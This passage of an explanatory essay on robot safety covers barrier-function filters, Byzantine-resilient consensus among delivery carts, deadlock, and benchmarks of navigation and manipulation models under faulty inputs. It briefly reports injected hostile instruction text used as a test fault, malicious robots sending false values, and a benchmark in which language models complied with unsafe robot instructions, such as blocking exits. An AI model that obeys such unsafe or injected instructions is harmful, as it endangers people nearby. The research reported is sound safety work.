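where d is the distance to the obstacle, v is the speed, a is the deceleration and t_delay is the time before the brakes take effect. At 1.5 metres per second, with braking of 2 metres per second squared, the cart needs 1.5²/(2 × 2), or about 0.56 metres, to stop. A delay of 0.2 seconds adds another 0.30 metres. The cart therefore has to react when the obstacle is at least 0.86 metres away.

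Suppose the sensor overstates the distance by 0.5 metres, as a depth camera might when facing a glass door. The filter lets the cart keep its speed until the measured distance falls to 0.86 metres, when the true distance is 0.36 metres. The cart covers 0.30 metres of that before the brakes take effect, and hits the door at about 1.4 metres per second, only slightly slower than its original speed. The calculated value of h never fell below zero because it was based on the overstated distance. The condition tends to push a robot back into the safe region, but it can't do so here because the cart's measurements don't show that it has left.

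*Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) shows that when disturbances push on the robot, a barrier function can still keep it inside a somewhat larger version of the original region. This is useful if engineers have left enough space around the original region and know how large the disturbances can get.

The same goes for errors in distance. Engineers who know that the error never exceeds 0.5 metres can subtract 0.5 from every reading. The cart must then react at a measured distance of 1.36 metres, or slow to 0.87 metres per second so that it can still wait until the measured distance is 0.86 metres before reacting. A person walking towards the cart at 1.2 metres per second adds 1.1 metres, because the cart takes 0.95 seconds to stop. At full speed, the cart would have to react about 2.5 metres from anyone who might be walking towards it, so it would hardly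 ever reach full speed in a busy corridor. If nobody knows how large the error can be, no margin can restore the guarantee.

### Agreeing on a number when one robot is faulty

Robots in a team often need to agree on a number, such as a common speed or the position of an obstacle that only some of them can see. In the basic method, called consensus, each robot repeatedly averages its value with those of its neighbours, the robots it can hear or observe. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2012) point out in *Consensus of Multi-Agent Networks in the Presence of Adversaries* that one robot that never changes its value can pull all the others' values towards its own, which could be dangerous in a physical system.

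Suppose five carts are choosing a common speed. Four work properly and start with 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 metres per second. The fifth always reports 5.0. If every working cart averages all five values, their chosen speed is 1.76 after one round and 2.41 after two, and it keeps rising towards 5.

A Byzantine robot is a team member that sends wrong information or acts wrongly in arbitrary ways, because of a fault or malice. Researchers in this field reserve the word for robots that can also send different values to different neighbours. They call a robot malicious if it must send the same false value to everyone, even when the cause is a broken sensor. According to *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches* (2022), which term applies depends partly on how the robots communicate. A robot with a separate link to each neighbour can send each one a different value, while a robot that broadcasts by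 radio, or whose neighbours watch it through cameras, gives them all the same information.

The weighted mean-subsequence-reduced algorithm, or W-MSR, handles both kinds. Its designers first pick F, the largest number of faulty robots they want to tolerate. As Usevitch and Panagou (2017), in *r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs*, set it out, each working robot then does the following in every round:

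1. It sorts the values it has received from its neighbours.
2. Of the values above its own, it discards the F highest, or all of them if there are F or fewer.
3. It does the same with the lowest of the values below its own.
4. It averages the remaining values with its own.

In the next table, F is 1 and the fifth cart is Byzantine. It reports 5.0 to carts A and B, and 0.0 to carts C and D.

| Working cart | Starting value | Values discarded | New value |
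|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 5.0 | 0.95 |
| B | 0.9 | 5.0 and 0.8 | 1.00 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.0 and 1.1 | 0.90 |
| D | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.95 |

The working carts started 0.3 apart and are now 0.1 apart. If the fifth cart keeps sending false values in the same way, the working carts will be within about 0.03 of each other after another round. They don't need to identify the faulty cart. Cart B discards a correct value along with the false one, but the team still converges without it. If the faulty cart sent a plausible false value, such as 1.05, that value could be counted, but it could never move the team outside the range of 0.8 to 1.1 in which the working carts started.

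### Why four carts are too few

W-MSR only works if the robots have enough neighbours in the right places, which is measured by r-robustness. A network is r-robust if, for any two non-overlapping groups of robots, at least one group contains a robot with r or more neighbours outside that group. This prevents any group from being cut off from the others' values.

A network can tolerate F Byzantine robots if it is (2F + 1)-robust, so a 3-robust network is enough to tolerate one. Usevitch and Panagou note that a team of n robots in which every robot hears every other is n/2-robust, rounded up. A team of five is therefore 3-robust, but a team of four is only 2-robust, because if you divide it into two pairs, each robot has just two neighbours outside its own pair. Adding radio links can't help, since the four robots already have every possible link. Meeting the condition takes at least 4F + 1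 robots, or nine for two Byzantine robots.

The four delivery carts in the hospital example would therefore be one too few for the theorem to apply. They might still tolerate one Byzantine cart, because the condition is sufficient rather than necessary, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Broadcasting every message to all the carts would help, because a lying cart would then have to tell the others the same thing. The weaker condition for malicious robots would apply, and four carts can meet it with one liar among them.

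Ordinary measures of network connectivity can be misleading here. LeBlanc and colleagues give an example with nine robots, split into a group of four and a group of five. Each robot receives values from every other robot in its own group and from at most two in the other. You would have to remove five robots to disconnect this network. But if F is 2 and the two groups start with different values, each robot discards the other group's values as extremes and never changes its own. The team never agrees, even though all nine robots are working correctly. *Resilient Consensus via Voronoi Communication Graphs* (2022) describes the same kind of failure in teams whose robots have too few neighbours.

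There is also no known efficient way to check the robustness of an arbitrary network. Usevitch and Panagou avoid the check by arranging the links in a pattern. If the robots communicate in a ring, and each listens to the k robots before it, the network's robustness is at least k/2, rounded up, however many robots there are. Listening to five others is therefore enough to tolerate one Byzantine robot, whether the fleet has six robots or six hundred. This makes the requirement easier for large fleets to meet than for small teams, provided their robots can maintain the right links.

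### Keeping the team in touch as it moves

Those links are harder to maintain between mobile robots, because two robots can lose contact by driving apart. *Maintaining Strong r-Robustness in Reconfigurable Multi-Robot Networks using Control Barrier Functions* (2024) uses barrier functions for this problem too, applying the margin h to the network so that robots don't move in ways that would stop the followers from agreeing with their leader.

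Many such methods need to know the state of the whole network, which is a problem when some robots supply false information. Lee and Panagou (2025), in *Distributed Resilience-Aware Control in Multi-Robot Networks*, designed a controller that combines agreement with collision avoidance and uses only what each robot can observe or hear from its neighbours. They first proved a simpler condition for coping with malicious robots. In a team of n robots, every working robot needs at least half of n (rounded down) plus F neighbours. They then wrote one barrier function for the number of neighbours and another for the distance between robots, merged the two, and gave each robot its own share of the resulting condition.

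They tested the controller in a simulation with 11 robots, two of them malicious, so each working robot needed at least seven neighbours. Robots could communicate within 3 metres and had to stay at least 0.3 metres apart. They deliberately chose a task in which the robots' ordinary controllers steered them in four different directions, which would have broken up the network. The malicious robots broadcast random numbers to disrupt the agreement, and in two of the three scenarios they also sent false information about how well connected they were.

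The working robots reached agreement every time, and no robots collided. When the malicious robots understated their connections, the others stayed closer to them and the team became more compact. When the malicious robots overstated their connections, the team spread out further, and one malicious robot ended up with fewer than seven neighbours, but every working robot kept at least seven. In all three scenarios, the robots eventually stopped spreading out, because the controller kept them safe and in agreement by not letting them complete their intended journeys.

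Experiments have also used real robots. In *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy*, Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo had up to 24 physical robots jointly estimate a feature of their surroundings. Each robot needed digital tokens to contribute. The robots tracked the tokens on a blockchain, a shared record that no single robot could rewrite, and Byzantine robots soon ran out. The paper is part of an active line of research. *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (2026) cites it alongside papers on fault detection, Byzantine robots in shared mapping, and swarms of self-interested robots. RoboRebound, another defence for robot teams, aims to limit how long a compromised robot can keep interacting with the others.

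Tokens can also introduce a weakness. *Securing Federated Learning in Robot Swarms using Blockchain Technology* (2024) describes experiments in which robots pool what they have learned and earn tokens for useful contributions. The scheme rewards good behaviour so that a robot can recover from a temporary fault, but this lets a "smart" Byzantine robot contribute honestly at first and then spend its tokens on corrupting the shared model. Such robots consistently earned more tokens than the honest ones, especially when there were three or more of them.

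### What the proofs take for granted

The case for transfer looks good so far, because the older fields have methods for avoiding collisions and tolerating faulty teammates, with proofs of exactly when those methods work. How much the methods cover in a real building depends on whether the proofs' assumptions hold there.

The barrier condition needs an accurate position for everything the robot might hit, and the half-metre error shows what happens without one. It also needs a correct model of how the robot moves. Lee and Panagou's proof uses about the simplest model possible, in which a robot instantly reaches any velocity its controller commands. A loaded cart on a wet floor can't do that. Ames and colleagues describe how to handle more realistic machines, but the designers have to know the machine's properties, such as how hard it can brake, and those can change with the load and the floor.

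W-MSR needs an upper limit on the number of faulty robots. Such a limit is reasonable if faults arise independently, as when a wheel sensor wears out on one cart, but much less so for a fleet running the same software, where one bug can make every robot wrong at once. If only one cart is still right, its values might be the extreme ones, and the others would discard them. The guarantee also covers only what robots report. Lee and Panagou assume that malicious robots drive normally and don't ram anyone, reasoning that a saboteur would want to avoid detection, and they leave attacks that combine false reports with dangerous driving to future work. Their reasoning doesn't apply to accidental faults such as a broken steering motor.

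### Safe robots that get stuck

Robots can also satisfy every condition and still get stuck. If two carts meet head-on in a corridor too narrow for them to pass, and both obey a barrier condition on the gap between them, each slows down as the gap closes. If they start with 2 metres of margin and γ is 1 per second, they have just over a centimetre left after five seconds and have practically stopped. They never touch, but they never get past each other. This is a deadlock, in which each robot is waiting for a change that only another robot can make. ORCA can also produce deadlocks, for instance when robots reach a doorway from opposite sides and the permitted velocities leave neither a way through.

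In the 1970s, Leslie Lamport introduced what is now a standard distinction in computer science between safety, which means that bad things don't happen, and liveness, which means that good things eventually do. A barrier function provides only safety. Ames and colleagues show how to combine it with a second condition that draws the robot towards its goal, but their controller relaxes the goal condition when the two conflict. Lee and Panagou's proof relies on the fact that standing still always satisfies their barrier condition. Putting safety first is right for preventing collisions, but two stationary carts can block a bed on its way to the operating theatre, and a drone may fall if stopping means cutting its motors.

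Engineers can resolve many deadlocks with rules about which robot goes first, or with a central planner that gives each robot a time slot for the corridor. These solutions also come from older fields, so deadlock doesn't refute the case for transfer. But engineers who transfer a collision-avoidance method also have to design the traffic system around it. If that system uses a central planner, every robot depends on the planner.

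The older fields may also be less complete than their proponents suggest. In a 2019 paper meant to correct the imbalance, Ames and colleagues wrote that control theory had arguably given safety much less attention than liveness.

### Avoiding collisions and choosing the right action

The next objection is that, although the older methods work, collisions are not the main problem. Some writers on AI safety distinguish between action safety and decision safety. Action safety concerns the physics of a movement, such as whether the robot hits something or pushes too hard, while decision safety concerns whether the movement was right in the circumstances. A cart can park across the entrance to a resuscitation room without hitting or pushing anyone, but the decision to park there is dangerous. These writers tend to think that existing engineering handles action safety well and that decision safety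 has almost no safeguards.

The history of safety engineering fits the second half of that claim. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in embodied AI, describes functional safety, a tradition that aims to prevent harm from random hardware failures and systematic software faults. Its engineers analyse what could go wrong and assign a required level of reliability to each protective function. The survey divides a robot into four layers (physical parts, system software, decision-making and cloud services) and places functional safety mainly in the first two. A later tradition, associated with robots that work beside people, limits the force and pressure a robot may exert on a human body. A robot whose emergency stop meets these standards may still enter a room it should have stayed out of.

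The first half of the claim, that action safety is already well handled, holds only when a robot has accurate information about its surroundings and uses methods built for the purpose. Many AI-driven robots lack one or both. In the tabletop tests by Cui and colleagues, the conventional motion planner avoided the simulated hand better than their best vision-language-action model (VLA) did, but the planner had exact information about the scene, which a cart in a real corridor does not have.

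The two kinds of safety also overlap. If a hospital can write down a rule such as "never stop within 2 metres of the resuscitation room", engineers can turn it into a barrier function, and the cart's filter will enforce it like any other distance limit. Decision safety is hard where nobody can write the rule down in advance, or where the rule depends on something the robot can't easily perceive. A cart may need to stay out of a side room because a doctor is giving a family bad news, but the room looks the same on a map as before. The imagined medicine robot that serves women last would pass every test of distance and force. The older fields have ways to enforce a known limit, but they offer much less help in deciding which limits a particular situation calls for.

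### Putting a filter around a learned model

If methods from the older fields transfer, the obvious next step is to put a barrier-function filter around a learned model. The model outputs a command, and the filter changes it only as much as safety requires before it reaches the motors. Engineers wouldn't need to understand or retrain the model, and they could later replace it with a better one without a new safety proof.

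Researchers in embodied AI are starting to include these older methods in their own accounts of the field. Feng and colleagues recommend checking a robot's proposed plans and actions against physical constraints as well as for harmful meaning, since an instruction with no harmful words can still lead to a dangerous movement. They also want safeguards, some of them in hardware, that can block a command while the robot is running. Their definition of safety includes controllability, which they base on barrier functions and on shielded reinforcement learning, where a separate program blocks the learning system's unsafe actions. They suggest measuring controllability by how often a robot satisfies its barrier conditions and how quickly its hardware cut-offs respond.

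However, the filter brings back a problem that VLAs seemed to avoid. Calculating h requires the positions and motion of obstacles, and a VLA has no map to provide them. Engineers therefore have to build a second system to locate the obstacles, which is much of the work of building a conventional pipeline. If that system relies on the same camera as the VLA, both can miss a glass door, and the filter will approve the command that drives the cart into it. A separate sensor, such as a bumper or a laser scanner, makes a shared mistake less likely. Feng and colleagues similarly point out that an attacker's false satellite position or fake laser reflection can get past a robot's high-level checks, because the command is reasonable given the sensor readings.

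A filter can also leave the model in situations absent from its training. Suppose a cart's VLA learned only from recordings in which the path was clear, and it keeps outputting forward commands that the filter blocks. The cart stands still in front of the obstacle, whereas a conventional planner would have looked for another route. Training the model together with its filter might help, but then engineers could no longer treat the model as an interchangeable part. Without joint training, the filter turns some collisions into deadlocks. That is an improvement in most hospital corridors, but a much more doubtful one for a driverless car on a level crossing.

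## The case that navigation is harder to make safe

A third explanation for the gap is that navigation is the harder problem, so its safety would lag even if researchers gave it as much attention as manipulation. An arm bolted to a bench sees the same table from the same angle all day, while a hospital cart drives from a bright lobby into a dim corridor, meets glass doors and hurrying staff, and makes dozens of decisions in a row before it arrives. It can misread its surroundings or its instructions, accumulate small errors, or misjudge people who are reacting to it.

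### Misreading the surroundings

In *NavTrust*, Jiang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026) tested how seven published navigation systems perform when given bad information. Three of them (ETPNav, NaVid and Uni-NaVid) follow a route described in words, and four (VLFM, WMNav, L3MVN and PSL) search for a named object. The main tests ran in simulated copies of real buildings, which the researchers had kept out of the training data. In each test, software damaged one input in one way.

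| Input | Faults |
|---|---|
| Colour image | Motion blur, dim light, dim light with sensor noise, dirt on the lens, flare, poor focus, a black disc in the middle of the view, whole frames going black |
| Depth reading | Random noise, missing readings (as from glass), echoes from corners and shiny surfaces, coarse rounding |
| Instruction | A different writing style, capital letters, hidden words, a misleading phrase at the start, hostile text in the model's hidden instructions |

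The performance retention score is the average share of its normal success that a system keeps:

$$\text{PRS}(a) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{m_{a,k}}{m_{a,0}}$$

Here K is the number of faults, m_{a,0} is system a's success rate with undamaged inputs, and m_{a,k} is its success rate with fault k. L3MVN, for example, normally finds its object in 50% of runs. With the four depth faults, it succeeded in 2%, 25%, 34% and 51%. Dividing each rate by 50% gives 0.04, 0.50, 0.68 and 1.02, which average 0.56. The score compares each system only with itself, so a system that navigates equally poorly with and without faults scores 1.

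Poor focus, flare and dirt on the lens lowered success by only about 6% to 7% on average. When frames randomly went black, success fell by 22% for NaVid, 25% for Uni-NaVid and 27% for PSL, which all rely on colour images alone. ETPNav and L3MVN also use a depth camera, which measures the distance to each point in view. Success fell by 15% for ETPNav and did not fall for L3MVN. Dim light with sensor noise was the worst fault for the colour-only systems, lowering success by 29% for NaVid and 31% for PSL.

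VLFM did best, keeping 0.94 of its success across the image faults. NaVid kept 0.62 and Uni-NaVid 0.64 on Room-Across-Room, a set of route descriptions in several languages. Jiang and colleagues attribute VLFM's result to its design. It builds a map from depth readings, then uses a vision-language model trained on a wide variety of pictures to estimate which unexplored edge of the map is most likely to lead to the object. Blur doesn't distort the map, and the estimate needs only the picture's general content, whereas NaVid and Uni-NaVid have to get all their information from the video.

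This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't isolate it. VLFM had to find a chair or a bed, while the other two had to follow a paragraph of directions, so the difference in scores could partly reflect the tasks.

VLFM's score also doesn't measure how well it copes with a faulty depth camera. With noisy depth readings, its success rate fell from 50% to zero. The same fault reduced ETPNav's success rate only from 56% to 53%, and WMNav's from 55% to 49%. WMNav reasons from a panoramic colour image and uses depth mainly to locate objects. Missing depth readings, which simulate the effect of glass, reduced ETPNav's success rate to 37%. A depth camera that helps a cart through a dark corridor can therefore still mislead it at a glass door.

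Changes in lighting can make a robot fail even when its camera works perfectly. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Shedding Light on VLN Robustness*, changed only the brightness of simulated indoor scenes. They tested two models, SPOC and FLaRe, on finding an object, fetching one and visiting every room. They took the runs that had succeeded in normal light and repeated each at a random brightness. Between 12% and 75% of the repeated runs failed, depending on the model and task. The 75% comes from SPOC fetching objects, which includes picking them up. In the two tasks that only involve moving around, 12% to 24% failed.

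They then looked for the worst lighting. Their program tried a slightly brighter and a slightly darker setting, kept whichever drove the robot further off course, and repeated the process. It also switched the light on or off whenever doing so would turn the robot away from its target. With both methods combined, 53% to 100% of the previously successful runs failed.

Chance may account for some of these failures. If a model's choices are partly random, as the paper's equations allow, some runs would have failed if repeated in the same light, and a search that tries each run many times will find more of these failures. In a preliminary test, the success rate varied by nearly ten percentage points as the brightness changed, with no clear trend. With 200 runs at each setting, chance alone could produce that much variation.

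*Rethinking the Embodied Gap in Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence. NaVid's success rate fell from 22.4% to 10.0% when the simulated ceiling lights were dimmed from a daytime to a night-time level. The success rates of two smaller models with depth cameras hardly changed, going from 18.8% to 17.4% and from 22.0% to 22.3%. These results fit the pattern in NavTrust, and with 1,347 test routes, NaVid's fall is unlikely to be due to chance.

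### Misreading the instruction

Some changes to the wording of instructions hurt the three route-following systems in NavTrust much more than others. Capital letters changed success by at most 2%. Hiding half of the less important words lowered success by 12% for NaVid, 21% for Uni-NaVid and 28% for ETPNav. When a language model rewrote the instructions in a friendly or beginner's style, success fell by 13% to 18% for NaVid and 26% to 33% for ETPNav. With a formal or professional style, it fell by 22% to 26% for NaVid and 37% to 40% for ETPNav. Misleading phrases at the start of an instruction lowered success by roughly 10% to 30% across the three systems.

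Across all the instruction faults on Room-Across-Room, NaVid kept 64% of its success rate, Uni-NaVid 58% and ETPNav 48%. ETPNav handled damaged images and depth readings fairly well, but it was the worst of the three with unfamiliar wording. Jiang and colleagues suggest this is because its small language component was trained on a narrow range of instructions, while the other two got a broad vocabulary from large language models.

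A model with a broad English vocabulary may not have one in other languages. Uni-NaVid succeeded in 59% of runs with American English instructions but only 12% with Hindi and 11% with Telugu. ETPNav, which was trained on all of these languages, succeeded in 54% to 60%. A hospital could fix this weakness with better training data, so it is weak evidence that navigation is inherently hard.

### Four remedies

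Jiang and colleagues tried three remedies for damaged images and depth readings on ETPNav. Data augmentation mixes damaged inputs into the training data. In teacher-student distillation, a model trained that way guides a second model to make the same choices from damaged inputs. Adapters are small extra layers that learn to correct the damage while the original network stays unchanged.

| Remedy | Retention with image faults | Retention with depth faults |
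|---|---|---|
| Augmentation, new fault in every frame | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Augmentation, one fault for the whole run | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| The same, with more of the faults it handled worst | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| One fault for the whole run, more severe | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Teacher-student distillation | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Adapters | 0.33 | 0.89 |

Without any remedy, ETPNav scored 0.62 on depth faults, so adapters helped most there. But they badly impaired its handling of images, apparently because they didn't suit the network that processes images. With motion blur, ETPNav succeeded in 16% of runs with adapters and 66% with the best augmentation. Some results were also worse than the averages suggest. When depth readings went missing, ETPNav succeeded in 25% of runs after training with one fault per run, compared with 66% after distillation. Because the training and tests used the same kinds of fault, the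 scores may overstate how well these methods handle unanticipated faults.

The fourth remedy uses a language model to rewrite each instruction in the style of the navigator's training data and remove hostile text. A small model trained for this raised the instruction scores by 0.14 for NaVid, 0.20 for Uni-NaVid and 0.32 for ETPNav. Prompting OpenAI's o3, a much more capable general model, raised them by only 0.03, 0.08 and 0.20.

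Finally, Jiang and colleagues tested ETPNav and Uni-NaVid on a physical robot in a laboratory. With clean inputs, each reached the goal in 25 steps. In noisy low light and when frames went black, Uni-NaVid failed, while ETPNav took 50 and 52 steps, respectively. Augmentation reduced ETPNav's counts to 42 and 46. When the instruction used professional wording, Uni-NaVid took 55 steps and ETPNav failed. After the language model rewrote the instruction, Uni-NaVid took 33 steps and ETPNav took 49.

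These results point in the same direction as the simulation, but the paper reports only one step count for each condition and doesn't report how many runs each count is based on. NavTrust's scores are based on success rate and SPL, so they don't count collisions either.

### Mistakes that build up

Suppose a cart makes 50 decisions on its way to the laboratory, each with a 99% chance of being right. If a single mistake ruins the journey, its chance of arriving is

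$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.605$$

or about 60%. To arrive 95% of the time, it would need to be right in about 99.9% of its decisions.

The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and permanent. A cart that detects and corrects half of its mistakes effectively gets each decision right 99.5% of the time, and arrives in 78% of journeys. But a cart that has taken a wrong turn may see places its training didn't cover, which makes the next mistake more likely.

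Li, Tang and colleagues argue that the timing of a mistake also matters, because robots can often correct an early deviation, whereas a late one usually decides the outcome. They therefore gave more weight to later steps when searching for lighting that causes failures. This made a modest difference. On one task, for example, fixed lighting made 47% of FLaRe's runs fail with this weighting and 44% with equal weights.

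Navigating robots often make mistakes late in a run, when they have to decide to stop. *HumanoidVLN* (2026), a benchmark for two-legged robots, reports that in many runs the model NaVILA came close enough to the goal but failed to finish there. The share of runs that came close enough was, on average, 17 percentage points higher than the share that finished there. Wang, Xia and colleagues report that in 70% of runs, another model, NaVid, turned on the spot near the goal for more than 25 steps before it stopped.

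A robot's body can also cause navigation errors. Most simulators for vision-language navigation move the robot exactly as far as the model commands. Wang, Xia and colleagues built VLN-PE, a simulator with realistic physics in which humanoid, four-legged and wheeled robots can fall over or get stuck. Models trained in the older kind of simulator succeeded 34% less often in VLN-PE. NaVid did best, reaching the goal in 22.4% of runs in unfamiliar buildings and falling in 8.6%.

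One comparison isolates the effect of walking. A model called CMA, trained on idealised movement, succeeded in 21.3% of runs when the simulated humanoid also moved ideally. When the humanoid had to walk, the same model succeeded in 13.5% of runs, and the humanoid fell in 25.7%. Training on recordings of simulated walking raised success to 18.8% and cut falls to 18.6%. Wang, Xia and colleagues had already removed every route with stairs because the walking controller couldn't handle them reliably.

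Newer models do better on some robots. In *HumanoidVLN*, the best of four models averaged 43.6% success across four humanoids. But all four models did worst on the Unitree H1, which is 1.8 metres tall. They averaged 20.8% on it, compared with 32% to 37% on each of the other robots. An adult-sized robot that falls over in a hospital corridor is a hazard regardless of its destination.

Falling is mostly a problem for robots with legs, but compounding mistakes affect arms too. If an arm has to complete ten stages and succeeds at each 95% of the time, it finishes the whole task in, again, about 60% of attempts (0.95^10). *RoboSeed* (2026) reports results consistent with this for a recent manipulation model, which completed every run in a LIBERO suite about handling different objects but 92% of runs in the suite of long tasks. An arm's mistakes can also be harder to undo. An arm can't put spilled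 cleaning fluid back in the bottle, while a cart that takes a wrong turn can drive back to the junction. Compounding is therefore a reason to worry about any long task, but a weak reason to call navigation harder.

### People who react to the robot

Crowds pose a problem that better cameras don't solve. Suppose a cart 0.6 metres wide meets a nurse in a corridor 2.4 metres wide. She is half a metre wide, walks down the middle, and will reach the cart in 2.7 seconds. A cautious planner goes through these steps:

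1. It predicts where she will be at each moment. It can't be sure, so it allows for her drifting 0.3 metres to either side for every second it looks ahead.
2. It treats everywhere she might be as occupied.
3. It looks for a gap at least as wide as the cart.

The nurse starts with 0.95 metres free on each side. The planner allows for her possible drift, so it counts less than 0.6 metres as free on either side after 1.2 seconds, and 0.14 metres by the time she and the robot meet. It finds no safe way past and stops the robot, although the nurse would have had plenty of room.

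Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the Robot*, described the freezing robot problem, in which a robot in a crowd judges every path ahead unsafe and stops, or may make pointless detours instead. They argued that in a dense crowd, even perfect forecasts of each person's path wouldn't be enough to solve it. Suppose two nurses walk side by side down the middle of a 2.4-metre-wide corridor with 0.3 metres between them. They take up 1.3 metres and leave 0.55 metres on each side, so a robot cart 0.6 metres wide can't pass, however accurately it predicts their path. A human visitor would keep walking, because one of the nurses would move over a little.

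The planner's mistake is to predict the nurses as though the cart weren't there. Trautman and Krause's remedy is joint prediction, in which the robot forecasts its own path and everybody else's together. In outline, the probability of a combination of paths is

$$p(r, x_1, \dots, x_n) \propto \psi(r, x_1, \dots, x_n)\; p(r) \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i)$$

where r is the robot's path, each x is one person's path, and each p is the forecast for that individual alone. The factor ψ is close to zero if any two of them would be too close at the same moment, and close to one otherwise. A future in which both nurses hold their course and the cart drives into them gets almost no probability. A future in which one nurse moves 5 centimetres over is only slightly less likely than her individual forecast, and nobody collides in it, so it comes out ahead. The cart then follows its own part of the most likely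 combination.

Like ORCA, this approach only works if the people nearby also move to avoid a collision. If the cart overestimates their cooperation, it drives at someone, whereas a frozen cart only blocks the corridor. A barrier function could force the cart to stop in time, but one strict enough to do so would make it freeze again. It is hard to choose how much to rely on strangers, and an arm working alone at a bench doesn't have this problem.

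The closest benchmark evidence comes from HA-VLN, which adds moving people to vision-language navigation. The original paper, *Human-Aware Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2024), counted a run as successful only if the robot reached its goal without a collision. In *HA-VLN 2.0*, Dong, Wu and colleagues (2025) extended the benchmark to 910 simulated people in 90 buildings, including groups talking and people walking downstairs. BEVBert, the best of the navigation models they trained on the benchmark, succeeded in 21% of runs in unfamiliar buildings and had a collision rate of 55%. The 21% figure isn't comparable with an ordinary success rate because success is defined more strictly and the instructions average 112 words, about four times as long as the originals.

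A more useful comparison replaced the people with cylinders and removed the additional movements and group scenes. The collision rate for a version of BEVBert that had not trained among people dropped from 56% to 35%, and its success rate rose from 15% to 19%. ETPNav's collision rate dropped from 71% to 53%. People made the task harder than stationary obstacles did, although the models still collided in a large share of runs with cylinders.

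The simulated people in HA-VLN replay preset movements and never respond to the robot, so it can't show whether joint prediction would help. About 85% of those who move travel 1.5 metres or less, which makes the test easier than navigating a corridor at a change of shift. Dong and colleagues also ran a four-legged robot among two to four volunteers, who could react to it. The robot managed in moderately busy spaces but had trouble in tight corridors and when people suddenly converged, though the main account gives no collision rate for those trials.

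### Blocking other people's way

A robot that gets through the corridor may still do something it shouldn't when it arrives. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few measurements of alignment with a separate category for path planning. It gave 22 language models 3,403 scenarios in which a robot receives an unsafe instruction, and recorded how often each model complied. The path-planning category covers keeping emergency exits clear, not blocking passages and leaving people a safe way through.

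| Category | Average violation rate, 22 models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Respecting privacy and social norms | 57% | 41% |
| Physical harm to people, animals or other robots | 54% | 11% |
| Path planning | 53% | 3% |
| Handling uncertainty, such as unlabelled substances | 52% | 4% |
| Hazardous operations | 52% | 13% |
| Following safety rules | 51% | 32% |
| Damage to equipment or surroundings | 48% | 5% |

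In averages that count every model equally, path planning ranks third of seven, close to most of the others. For 16 of the 22 models, its violation rate was higher than the model's overall rate, usually by a few percentage points. But Claude Haiku 4.5 went along with 71% of the unsafe path-planning instructions and GPT-5.2 with 3%, so whatever GPT-5.2's developers did differently mattered much more than whether the danger involved a route.

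These scores are weak evidence about navigation. No robot moves in the test, and the routes at risk are mostly those of other people, not the robot. An arm could violate the same rule by setting a box down in front of a fire exit. The test also depends on someone giving an unsafe instruction, but a cart might block the exit after a reasonable request to wait nearby.

### Whether robot arms do any better

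If all this attention has made manipulation safer, or if manipulation is just easier, robot arms should withstand disturbances better than carts do. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the closest equivalent of NavTrust for arms. It tested ten VLAs on the LIBERO tasks while varying seven things: the camera's position, the arm's starting pose, the instruction, the lighting, the background, image noise and the layout of objects. The table gives success rates in percent for four of the models. The last column applies NavTrust's retention formula to all seven kinds of change.

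| Model | Normal | Camera moved | New starting pose | Reworded instruction | New lighting | Image noise | Share of success kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 76.7 | 0.75 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 79.4 | 0.59 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 25.3 | 0.49 |
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 4.4 | 19.3 | 0.21 |

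OpenVLA-OFT's 0.75 is the highest of the ten and OpenVLA's 0.21 is the lowest. On these figures, the robot arms of 2025 were no more robust than the navigation systems in NavTrust, several of which kept a larger share of their success rate. But the two benchmarks use different disturbances, and NavTrust's don't include moving the camera or changing where the robot starts.

A fairer comparison uses only lighting and image noise, which resemble NavTrust's image faults. On those two, five of the arm models kept 83% to 87% of their success and the other five kept between 15% and 63%. NaVid and Uni-NaVid scored 0.62 and 0.64 on Room-Across-Room, about level with the best of the weaker group, while VLFM scored 0.94, higher than any of the arm models. Fei and colleagues found that a second camera on the arm's wrist helped a great deal, since it gave a steady close-up when the main view changed.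 Depth cameras similarly helped carts in the dark.

Changing the camera's position causes problems for both manipulators and navigating robots. In VLN-PE, the navigation model CMA succeeded in 16.0% of runs on a humanoid but only 4.7% on a four-legged robot, whose camera was only about half a metre above the floor.

Rewording instructions harmed the arms' performance less than most other changes, but tests by Fei and colleagues suggest this may be because the arms were largely ignoring the instructions. When the instruction was deleted, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on the suite of object-handling tasks, and much worse only on long tasks. When the researchers changed the request from alphabet soup to tomato sauce, and made similar changes to other tasks, success dropped almost to zero because the arm usually carried on with the task it had learned. The navigation systems in NavTrust,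 by contrast, wandered almost at random when all the words were hidden, so they had been using their instructions. An arm that ignores its instructions looks robust to rewording, but it would be unsafe for tasks such as handling medicines.

The arms do have a large lead in absolute terms. OpenVLA-OFT completed an average of 73% of disturbed tasks, while ETPNav completed only 65% of undisturbed routes. Much of that lead comes from differences between the tests, because LIBERO models usually practise the tasks they will face, whereas the navigators were tested in unfamiliar buildings. A cart that always worked on one ward might do considerably better.

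Manipulation has also improved quickly since Fei and colleagues published their benchmark. The model in *RoboSeed* succeeded in 96.8% of ordinary LIBERO runs and 80.0% of disturbed ones without additional training, keeping 83% of its success. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) reports 69.7% success with a moved camera and 66.0% with a new starting pose, the two changes that had reduced success the most a year earlier. That system describes the arm's movements relative to its current view rather than to a fixed point in the room, so a shifted view changes less of what the model has to work out.

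## The case that teams fail in ways single robots do not

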